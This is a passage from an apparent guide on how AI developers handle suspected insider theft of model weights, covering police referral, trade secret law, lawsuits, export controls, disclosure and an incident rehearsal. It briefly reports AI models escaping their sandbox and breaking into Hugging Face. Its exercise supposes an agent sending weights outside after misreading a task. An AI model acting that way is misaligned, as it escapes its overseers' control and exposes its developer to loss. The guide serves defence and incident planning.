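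So far, the company does not have to report the theft to California or New York. If it learns on March 10 that someone has used the stolen model to injure a person, it must report to New York by the same hour on March 13 and to California by March 25. If more deaths or serious injuries are imminent, it must warn a suitable authority by March 11.

### Calling the police

If a complete copy of the weights may have left the company and nobody is in immediate danger, the company should usually tell the FBI before it tells regulators. Agents will want to search the suspect's home before the SEC filing makes the theft public. In the example, they would have eight days to get a warrant and do so. The company can then report to regulators within their deadlines, since most of these reports are confidential. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws.

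To get a search warrant, agents need probable cause, which means facts that link a crime to a particular place or account. A developer that reports only that its model may be missing gives them few such facts. The Justice Department's checklist for victims of trade secret theft covers what the secret is, what it is worth, how the company protected it and what confidentiality agreements the suspect signed. The FBI rarely needs the weights themselves, but the developer should add the file's hash value, the transfer logs, the serial number of any drive, the address of any cloud account and the name of an engineer who can explain these records to a judge.

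A developer that calls the police has less control over what happens next. Prosecutors decide whether to bring charges, when and for what, and they can continue even if the company changes its mind. An indictment is normally public and may describe the company's security failures. Agents may ask the company to leave a suspect in place for longer than it would like, and the case may move slowly. The FBI searched Ding's home eight days after Google cut off his access, but it didn't arrest Samaneh Ghandali until nearly two years after searching her home.

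A trial also risks exposing the secret, because the defence can dispute that it was a secret. Federal judges can seal documents and must let the owner argue for secrecy before ordering disclosure. The developer should give logs and other facts to the police, but take legal advice before handing over a lawyer's report, because sharing the report can forfeit its legal privilege.

#### When the company becomes the state's agent

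The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private employers. But it can also apply when an employer searches at the government's request, and a judge may then exclude what the employer finds from the criminal trial.

In *United States v. Walther* (1981), the federal appeals court that covers California threw out drug evidence found by an airline employee. Drug agents had paid him for earlier tips, and he opened a passenger's case hoping for another reward. The court asked whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had his own purpose.

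A developer has its own reasons to search its storage logs and work laptops. Even if agents ask for such a search, the company can often consent to it as the owner. The Ninth Circuit reached that result in *United States v. Ziegler* (2007), which concerned a copy of an employee's office computer. Courts are more likely to attribute a company's actions to the government when it searches personal phones or interviews employees. In 2019 a federal judge in New York found that prosecutors had in effect outsourced an investigation to Deutsche Bank. The bank had told a trader, Gavin Black, to answer its lawyers' questions or lose his job, so she treated his answers as compelled by the government. She gave him no remedy, because prosecutors had not used the answers against him.

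After its first call to the police, a developer should write down its own business reason for each new search. If investigators want something the company would not otherwise look for, they should get a warrant and search for it themselves.

### Trade secret theft and economic espionage

Two federal offences fit the theft of weights best.

| | Trade secret theft (18 U.S.C. 1832) | Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) |
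|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without permission | Same |
| Who benefits | The thief intends an economic benefit for anyone except the owner | The thief intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one |
| Harm to the owner | The thief intends or knows it | Not required |
| Link to commerce | The secret relates to a product or service used, or intended for use, across state or national borders | Not required |
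| Longest sentence per count | 10 years | 15 years |

Under both laws, attempts and conspiracies are crimes too, so prosecutors can charge someone who failed to get the whole file out.

The prosecution must also prove that the weights were a trade secret. Unpublished weights should qualify because they are valuable and rivals can't easily reproduce them, though no court has ruled on stolen weights. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect them, and a defence lawyer would argue that the measures were inadequate if hundreds of employees could open a copy without needing it for their work.

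In 2012 an appeals court applied the commerce requirement in a case that resembles the theft of an internal model. It overturned the conviction of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who had copied code from the bank's high-speed trading system, because the bank used the system only internally and never meant to sell it. Later that year Congress widened the law to cover services as well as products. The law would now probably cover a model that a developer uses only to build other models, if those models are for sale.

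The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is less useful against insiders. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not violate it by opening files they are allowed to open, even if they do so for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who steals weights they had permission to read may therefore have committed trade secret theft but not computer fraud.

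#### Proving a link to a foreign government

Intent to benefit a foreign government is hard to prove because most thieves also want to benefit themselves. An engineer who starts an AI company in China may hope for state grants and expect officials to welcome the technology. But that evidence also fits someone who wants to get rich, and helping a country's economy is not the same as helping its government. Ding's espionage convictions were overturned on this issue. In 2009 a jury in San Jose did not convict two engineers whom prosecutors accused of seeking Chinese state money for a start-up based on stolen chip designs.

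Prosecutors do better when foreign officials have put their requests in writing. Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer convicted of economic espionage in 2009, had received letters and lists of technical questions from Chinese officials. Evidence like this is usually in private accounts or abroad, where an employer can't look for it. A developer should tell the FBI about any foreign contacts it knows of. It should not call the employee a spy, in public or in its court papers, based on a business plan.

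Britain's National Security Act 2023 sets a somewhat lower bar. A person can commit its trade secrets offence without knowing that they are acting for a foreign power, if they should reasonably realise it from other facts they know. The offence carries up to 14 years in prison.

### Suing the employee

A developer can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act without waiting for the police. It has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not, while prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. It can claim its losses and the thief's profits, plus up to twice that amount in additional damages if the theft was wilful and malicious. Few engineers could pay for a model that cost $200 million to train, so court orders matter more than damages.

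A temporary restraining order is the fastest of these, and xAI got one five days after it sued Li. The developer must show that it is likely to win and that, without the order, it will suffer harm that money can't repair. A judge can grant the order before hearing the other side, but normally for no more than 14 days at first. The order can forbid someone from using, copying or disclosing the weights. The Act doesn't let a judge ban a person from taking a job merely because of what they know, and California law generally disfavors such bans.

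The developer can also ask the court for a quick inspection of the employee's devices. Judges often appoint a neutral examiner, who copies the drives, searches for agreed file names and hash values, and reports only the matches. This keeps family photos and messages to the employee's lawyer private. English courts can also order a suspect, without warning, to allow a search of their home supervised by an independent lawyer.

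American courts can order a seizure without first notifying the suspect only in "extraordinary circumstances". The developer has to show that the suspect has the stolen material and would hide or destroy it if warned, and that an ordinary order would not work. It must also describe the material and, as far as it reasonably can, say where it is. Federal officers carry out the seizure, the court holds a hearing within seven days, and the developer may have to pay damages if the seizure was wrongful. In 2016 a New York judge ordered such a seizure against a former employee of the finance company Mission Capital, who had ignored earlier orders about the company's contact lists.

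A civil suit can interfere with a prosecution by warning the suspect. The suspect may then refuse to answer questions in the civil case to avoid self-incrimination, and the judge may pause that case until the criminal one ends. A developer that has called the FBI should agree on timing with prosecutors before it sues. California's professional rules also forbid lawyers from using the threat of prosecution as a bargaining tool.

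#### Apple, OpenAI and the new employer

A developer can sue the employee's new employer if that company acquired or used the secret and knew, or had reason to know, that someone had taken it improperly. A warning letter can give the new employer that knowledge from the day it arrives, but proving that the files reached the company is usually harder.

A dispute between Apple and OpenAI over plans for devices, not model weights, shows the difficulty from both sides. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI and former Apple employees, alleging that they had taken confidential information to help OpenAI build hardware. OpenAI denies this. On October 14 it made a similar accusation about someone who had moved from Apple to OpenAI, stayed for six months and gone back, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). OpenAI alleges that on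 June 2, their last day, the employee sent more than 100 files to personal accounts, including images of an unreleased device and details of its suppliers. It also alleges that the employee presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple managers.

Apple replied that its own review had found no supporting evidence. Its lawyers said the phone numbers OpenAI identified did not match the one the employee used for work at Apple, and that no OpenAI files had turned up in the places where the employee worked. They also said nobody had told Apple about the alleged presentation. By mid-October, no court had decided whether anyone had misused OpenAI's secrets.

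OpenAI's logs may well show that files went to personal accounts, but they can't show what happened on Apple's computers. OpenAI would need Apple's records or a witness from the meeting. A developer suing over weights would have the same problem, and the rival could make it worse by training the stolen model further until no file matched the original's hash. The developer could ask the court to let a neutral expert compare the two models.

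### What a court order can do about copied weights

A court can order a person to hand over every device, list every copy of the weights under oath and delete what remains, and it can jail them for disobeying. The order also binds anyone who knowingly helps them. An order can stop an established company from using stolen weights, since it has offices, bank accounts and customers to lose. A court might also order a rival to delete any model it built from the stolen weights.

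A court can't find copies that nobody has disclosed, and its orders have little effect on a foreign intelligence service or an anonymous person who has posted the file online. Once the weights are widely available, they may also stop being a trade secret, and the developer would then have no trade secret claim against strangers who download them. Copyright is an uncertain substitute because American law protects only human authorship, and weights are set automatically during training. After LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta sent copyright complaints to websites, but people kept sharing the model.

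Getting a court order quickly therefore matters more than how it is worded, because in the first hours there may be only one copy, on one drive that a court can order seized.

### Export controls

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. That left the US with no enforced export control written specifically for model weights. These rules change often, so a developer should check on the day of a theft whether a new rule has replaced it.

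Other restrictions may still apply. American rules restrict exports that would support weapons of mass destruction or certain foreign military and intelligence users, and sanctions forbid most dealings with listed people and companies. The thief may also have taken something that export rules do cover, such as designs for advanced chips. If so, the developer's lawyers should consider voluntarily telling the Commerce Department, which can reduce any penalty if the company's poor safeguards contributed to the loss.

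### Warning others on suspicion alone

A developer could warn governments and rivals before it has proved that anyone took its weights. Intelligence agencies may be able to see whether the model has appeared abroad, and an early warning gives them more time to look. A rival could check whether the same recruiter has approached its own staff. The allegations against Samaneh Ghandali illustrate the risk of not warning other companies, since she started work at another technology company eight months after Google dismissed her.

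A company that reports only when the law requires it may never report a theft. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state when its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI said it had informed law enforcement and other authorities anyway. KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed models escaping their controls, but other companies may have had escapes they didn't disclose. Thefts of model weights may also have gone undisclosed.

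One argument against early warnings is that most suspicions are wrong. If the developer in the earlier false-alarm example named a suspect to the government after every alert, about 96% of those named would be innocent, and some might lose a visa or a career. Naming a suspect to a rival developer could also amount to defamation or an informal blacklist. Warnings could leak, and a duty to report every suspicion might encourage companies to look less hard for theft.

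These objections apply mainly to naming people. A developer can report that a terabyte left a weight store without approval, and say which model is missing, without naming anyone. Logs can often support that suspicion within a day, while identifying who was responsible may take weeks. It would be sensible to report any large transfer from a weight store that the company still can't explain after 72 hours, or sooner if the model is dangerous. Rivals need even less information, and the method of theft and the recruiter's approach would be enough, without the suspect's name or the state of the company's defences.

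*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers regularly tell regulators, in a confidential annex, how many people have each level of access to their internal models, how they vet and monitor those people, and how many security violations they have recorded. The annex would be confidential because publishing these details could help malicious insiders get around the company's defences. The proposal covers routine reports, not individual thefts, but a regulator that already had this information would understand an urgent report of a theft faster. California already has part of this system. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

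A confidential report can still be stolen from the office that holds it, and a regulator with details of every leading developer's defences would be an attractive target for the same foreign services that want the weights. The annex should therefore leave out anything the regulator doesn't need, such as the exact settings of an alarm.

Developers can also warn each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an agreement to share information about threats and weaknesses. A 2015 federal law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of a cyberattack, provided they first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Leslie reports that Congress had extended the law only until September 30, 2026, so a developer's lawyers should check whether the protection still exists before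 the developer contacts a competitor.

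## Ending the case and rehearsing the next one

The developer has to decide what happens to the employee, whatever the police and regulators do. It may clear them, find the suspicion unproven, or conclude that they were careless, knowingly broke a rule or stole the weights. AI developers have published little about how they close such cases, so most of the procedure described here comes from general employment guidance, much of it British.

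### Five endings and the proof each needs

A criminal court can convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, but a British employer needs only to find guilt more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities"). Squire Patton Boggs' *UK Workplace Investigations Guide* puts the two standards at roughly 99% and 51%. If a company dismissed 100 people, each with a 51% chance of being guilty, about 49 of them would be innocent. With a 90% chance, about ten would be. A developer should therefore require clear evidence before it disciplines anyone, even where the law allows less.

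| Ending | What investigators have found | Proof to require | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared | An innocent explanation that checks out, or nothing left that points to the employee | No reasonable ground for suspicion remains | Full return to work |
| Unproven | Signs of theft that nobody can explain | Some grounds for suspicion, but no clear evidence | Return to work, with temporary limits on access to weights |
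| Careless | A mistake, such as moving a checkpoint to an unapproved server | Clear evidence of the act, which the employee often admits | Training or a warning |
| Proven misconduct | A knowing breach, such as lending a colleague a password | Clear evidence of the act and the knowledge | Warning or dismissal |
| Proven theft | A deliberate, unauthorised taking of weights | Clear evidence of the act, the person and the intent | Dismissal, and often a report to police or a lawsuit |

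Carelessness with weights can still be serious. According to Acas' *Step 5*, an employer can go straight to a final written warning if an employee's actions could seriously harm the business.

Most American employers can dismiss an employee without meeting any standard of proof, but some contracts promise dismissal only for good cause. The California Supreme Court's *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc.* (1998) concerned an insurance executive whose employer dismissed him after two colleagues accused him of sexual harassment. A jury decided that he had not done it and put his lost pay at $1.78 million. The court held that the jury should instead have decided whether the employer had reasonable grounds for its conclusion, and upheld an order for a new trial. The full test, as the Ninth Circuit (2009) quotes it, requires the employer to have substantial evidence from an adequate investigation,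 and to have told the employee of the accusation and let them respond.

An employer can lawfully dismiss an engineer for a theft that never happened, if its inquiry was sound. A court can also acquit someone whom an employer was right to dismiss. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage, but the judge later overturned those convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit China's government. Google could have dismissed him for copying its files without proving that intent.

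### Who decides, and how the employee answers

Acas' *Conducting workplace investigations* (2019) recommends that different people investigate the case, decide it and hear any appeal, each more senior than the last if possible. The investigator's report should separate undisputed facts, disputed facts and claims that the investigator could not substantiate. It can recommend formal action, informal action or none, but should not suggest a punishment. If the decision-maker rejects the recommendation, they should record why.

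Under the division of authority proposed earlier, the head of HR decides whether to dismiss the employee. An appeal could go to the chief executive or an independent director, if they had no part in the case.

The employee should get the findings and the main evidence in writing several days before the meeting. The company can let them read sensitive logs in a supervised room, with the alarm settings blacked out. If the employee raises something new, the decision-maker can pause the meeting and send the investigator to check it.

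The engineer might say an AI agent made the copy and ask for the agent's log. Acas gives the example of an employer who reasonably refuses to pay for fingerprint analysis after four witnesses saw an employee take an item. Retrieving a log is much cheaper and could settle the case, so a refusal would be hard to defend.

An employee can appeal because the punishment is too severe or the procedure was unfair, and the company should also consider new evidence. Ten working days is a reasonable time limit for appealing. The employee's access stays off until the appeal is decided, and if they win, they should return to work with back pay.

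American employers generally don't have to offer an appeal, but it gives them an inexpensive chance to find a mistake before a court does. Mistakes will soon cost employers more in Britain, where the cap on compensation for unfair dismissal ends on January 1, 2027, according to the government's *Unfair dismissal rights*. Awards to AI researchers could be large because their salaries are high.

### Dismissal and exit

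The company should collect the employee's devices at the dismissal meeting, or earlier if it has already suspended the employee. *Apple Says Ex-Worker Took 33 Files, Wiped Mac For OpenAI* (Moreno, 2026) reports Apple's allegation that an engineer who left for OpenAI downloaded at least 33 confidential files after his departure and wiped his work computer before returning it. If the allegation is true, Apple left his access open too long and let him keep the computer long enough to destroy evidence.

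Departing employees often sign a statement that they have kept no company material. Li signed one on August 1, 2025, his last day at xAI and a week after he had allegedly copied its files. xAI did not discover the copying for another ten days. According to the complaint in *X.AI Corp. v. Li* (2025), the form also required him to let the company verify that he had deleted its material from his personal systems. This requirement is more useful than the promise because it gives the company a contractual reason to ask for an inspection.

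If the employee refuses an inspection, the company has to ask a court to order one. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) required Li, within three business days, to list everywhere he had stored xAI's material and to hand over his devices, accounts and passwords for up to 14 days. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that Li also faced a possible criminal case and that his lawyer objected that complying might incriminate him. The judge let him identify the parts of the order he would refuse to follow and left that dispute for later.

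The company must pay the wages it owes, even if it suspects the employee of theft. Departing employees usually lose unvested shares, which are those they have not stayed long enough to earn. Whether a company can take back vested shares depends on the contract and local law. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which departing staff could lose vested equity if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.

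Money already paid out is harder to recover. xAI says it arranged Li's share sales, and that the last $2.2 million reached him on the day of the alleged copying. A company that arranges share sales could reserve the right to delay one while it has an open case against the seller, though using that right would alert the seller to the case.

The duty to keep secrets continues after dismissal, and the exit letter should list what that duty covers and repeat that the employee may still contact government agencies. The company can also write to the new employer, but the reply may offer little. OpenAI asked Apple for assurances about a former employee and did not get the ones it wanted, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims ex-employee took 100-plus secret files to Apple*. Suing the new employer can also fail. In June 2026 a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI over former staff for the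 second time, finding that asking new hires about their past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

Colleagues need to know that the person has left and no longer has access, and who has taken over their work. Acas' *Step 6* advises keeping the outcome and details confidential, but talking privately to staff who were directly involved. British employers don't have to give a reference. If they do, it must be fair and accurate, so it may have to mention the investigation.

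### Clearing someone

When an employee is cleared, the team should restore their access the same day. It can use its record of the access it removed during containment as a checklist, and someone should test each permission with the employee. Otherwise the employee may spend weeks discovering what no longer works, and have to explain why to colleagues each time.

After an investigation clears an employee, HR should correct their personnel file and remove them from any watch list. Security should mark the original alert as a false alarm so that the detector doesn't count it against them again. If the company gave the employee's name to the police, a regulator or another employer, the general counsel should write to each recipient with the result.

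The company should then delete the personal data it no longer needs, starting with copies of private phones and messages. Acas advises keeping a written record even of cases that need no action, but only for as long as necessary. A one-page record of the alert, the explanation and the outcome is usually enough, and the company can store it with its other closed alerts. If the employee may sue, a legal hold can prevent deletion, in which case a lawyer should seal the material until the hold ends.

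A cleared employee's reputation is harder to repair. Acas suggests privately telling the employee and everyone who knew about the case that there is nothing more to worry about. The employee should help choose the wording, because some will want an announcement and others will want nobody else to hear about the case. The company should also give them any bonus or promotion they missed because of the case, and a letter stating that it has cleared them.

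### When the case stays unproven

An unproven case is the hardest to end because the company can't tell whether the suspect is a thief or an employee it wrongly suspected, and has to treat both the same way. In the earlier example, someone with two independent warning signs had a 47% chance of being guilty. If 100 such cases stayed unresolved, dismissing everyone would punish about 53 innocent people, and restoring everyone's access would give about 47 thieves another chance.

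Investigators who cannot reach a conclusion should say so in their report, and Acas accepts this as a finding. They should not describe the employee as "probably guilty" in a file that a future manager might read.

The company can fairly limit the employee's access to weights, since nobody has a right to copy them. It could require a second person to approve each of the employee's requests and review their use of weight files for 90 days. The limits should end on a fixed date unless new evidence appears. The employee's pay, job title and chances of promotion should stay the same, and they should be able to ask someone outside the case to review the limits.

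Some jobs require direct access to the strongest models. Security staff may reasonably argue that 90 days is too short for someone who could copy a model alone, since a patient thief would wait. It is better to change the system so that nobody can copy a model alone, which also protects against thieves the company has never suspected. Until then, the company can offer the employee a comparable job elsewhere within it. It should not falsely claim that the employee's current job is redundant, because a court might treat the false reason as evidence that the company was hiding a worse one.

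### Reviewing the case

The response team should review each case within a few weeks of closing it, using the same measures every time:

- Time to detect runs from the first unauthorised copy to the first alert.
- Time to contain runs from the alert until a test confirms that the route is closed.
- Time to decide runs from the opening of the case to the written finding.
- The share of cases that clear the person should come with the share left unproven, so that the team can't improve one figure by relabelling the other.

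A high share of cleared cases may mean that the team opens them too easily. But if it opens cases on two signs as strong as those in the example, about half should involve no thief. A team that never clears anyone is probably missing innocent explanations. Pressure to decide quickly can also cause a team to miss them, so the review should also count successful appeals.

Outside surveys offer only a rough comparison. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) found that organisations took an average of 67 days to contain an insider incident, down from 81 a year earlier, and contained only 13% of incidents in under 30 days. The survey covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, paid for it. More than half of the incidents came from carelessness, and some involved outsiders using stolen credentials.

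IBM, which also sells security products, reports yearly on data breaches of all kinds. The 2026 edition gives a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. That figure includes the time before anyone noticed the breach, so it isn't comparable with the 67 days. Neither survey measures weight theft. A developer whose weights could be copied out in two hours should base its targets on its own transfer speeds.

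The executive owner, the general counsel and the heads of security and HR should see the full review. The board needs the measures and a list of unresolved weaknesses, but usually not names. When there are only one or two cases a year, even a percentage can reveal how a case ended, so the company should combine figures from several years before sharing them more widely.

Engineers can fix a weakness without knowing who exploited it. Acas advises investigators to put problems outside the scope of their inquiry in a separate document, and a developer can record every technical lesson separately in the same way. It can also announce rule changes in batches twice a year, so that staff can't easily connect a new rule with a colleague's absence. For training, the developer can combine details from several cases and change the job, the model and the dates.

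### A 72-hour rehearsal

In a tabletop exercise, the team talks through an invented incident. CISA offers adaptable packages for these exercises, including insider threat scenarios. Its *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) is for planners only. Likewise, the planner of the exercise below should reveal each row only when the players reach it. The players can cover the exercise's 72 hours in an afternoon.

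Dana is an engineer in San Francisco. The model has 500 billion weights, which take up one terabyte at two bytes each.

| Time | New facts | Decision due | Owner | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 7 p.m. | Dana's account is copying data from a weight store to an outside cloud address, without approval | Block the transfer and suspend access | Investigator on duty | Phoning Dana to ask about it |
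| Saturday, 10 a.m. | The block stopped Friday's transfer at 60 gigabytes, but another 190 went to the same address on Wednesday | Extend the suspension before it lapses at 7 p.m.; call the police | Executive owner for the suspension; general counsel for the police | Assuming that the block prevented the loss |
| Sunday, 4 p.m. | Dana has flown to Lisbon with a work laptop, on leave approved in the spring | Update the police; lock the laptop | General counsel; investigator on duty for the laptop | Treating the trip as a confession, or erasing the laptop |
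| Monday, 9 a.m. | Ten days before the alert, Dana filed a safety complaint that staff could copy weights out unnoticed | Decide whether to search messages and interview Dana | Independent reviewer | Dropping the case, or rushing to dismiss Dana |
| Monday, 7 p.m. | The police don't object to an interview; nobody knows who owns the cloud account | Decide what to tell regulators; plan the interview | General counsel for the reports; employment lawyer for the interview | Waiting to report the loss until someone has proved who did it |

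On Friday, 60 gigabytes looks like a small part of the model. On Saturday, the team's research engineer should point out that the model would take up only 250 gigabytes if someone had compressed it to half a byte per weight. Wednesday's transfer, which went out in pieces too small to set off the alarm, brings the total to exactly 250 gigabytes, so a complete copy may have left.

The investigators also have to establish who was using the account. Badge records put Dana in the office on Friday evening, but someone should check them against the camera footage. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) reports that Google learned from camera footage that Ding's badge records were false. The company can't stop Dana from boarding the plane on Sunday. Only the authorities might be able to, which is why the call on Saturday matters.

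The team should have screened for a protected disclosure when it opened the case on Saturday, but the person who runs the reporting channel did not answer until Monday. That person needs a deputy to cover weekends. The complaint suggests an innocent motive, since Dana may have been trying to prove that the weakness was real, but Dana could have proved it by sending a small test file instead of a whole model. The reviewer could approve an interview and a search limited to the transfers while Dana's access stays suspended. Dismissing Dana on Monday morning would risk a retaliation claim. In *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), Devin Kim is suing xAI and SpaceX for both whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination.

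The first reporting deadline may be only hours away by Monday evening, because the team learned on Saturday morning that someone might have taken a complete copy of the weights. The general counsel can report the loss without naming Dana.

The planner should prepare two endings and choose one at random after the players make their last decision. In one, the cloud account belongs to a buyer. In the other, it belongs to an outside evaluator, and Dana's AI agent sent the weights there after misreading an assigned task. Good decisions should be defensible under both endings. Restoring Dana's access on Saturday would be a disaster if the account belonged to a buyer, and dismissing Dana on Sunday would be unjust if the agent was at fault.
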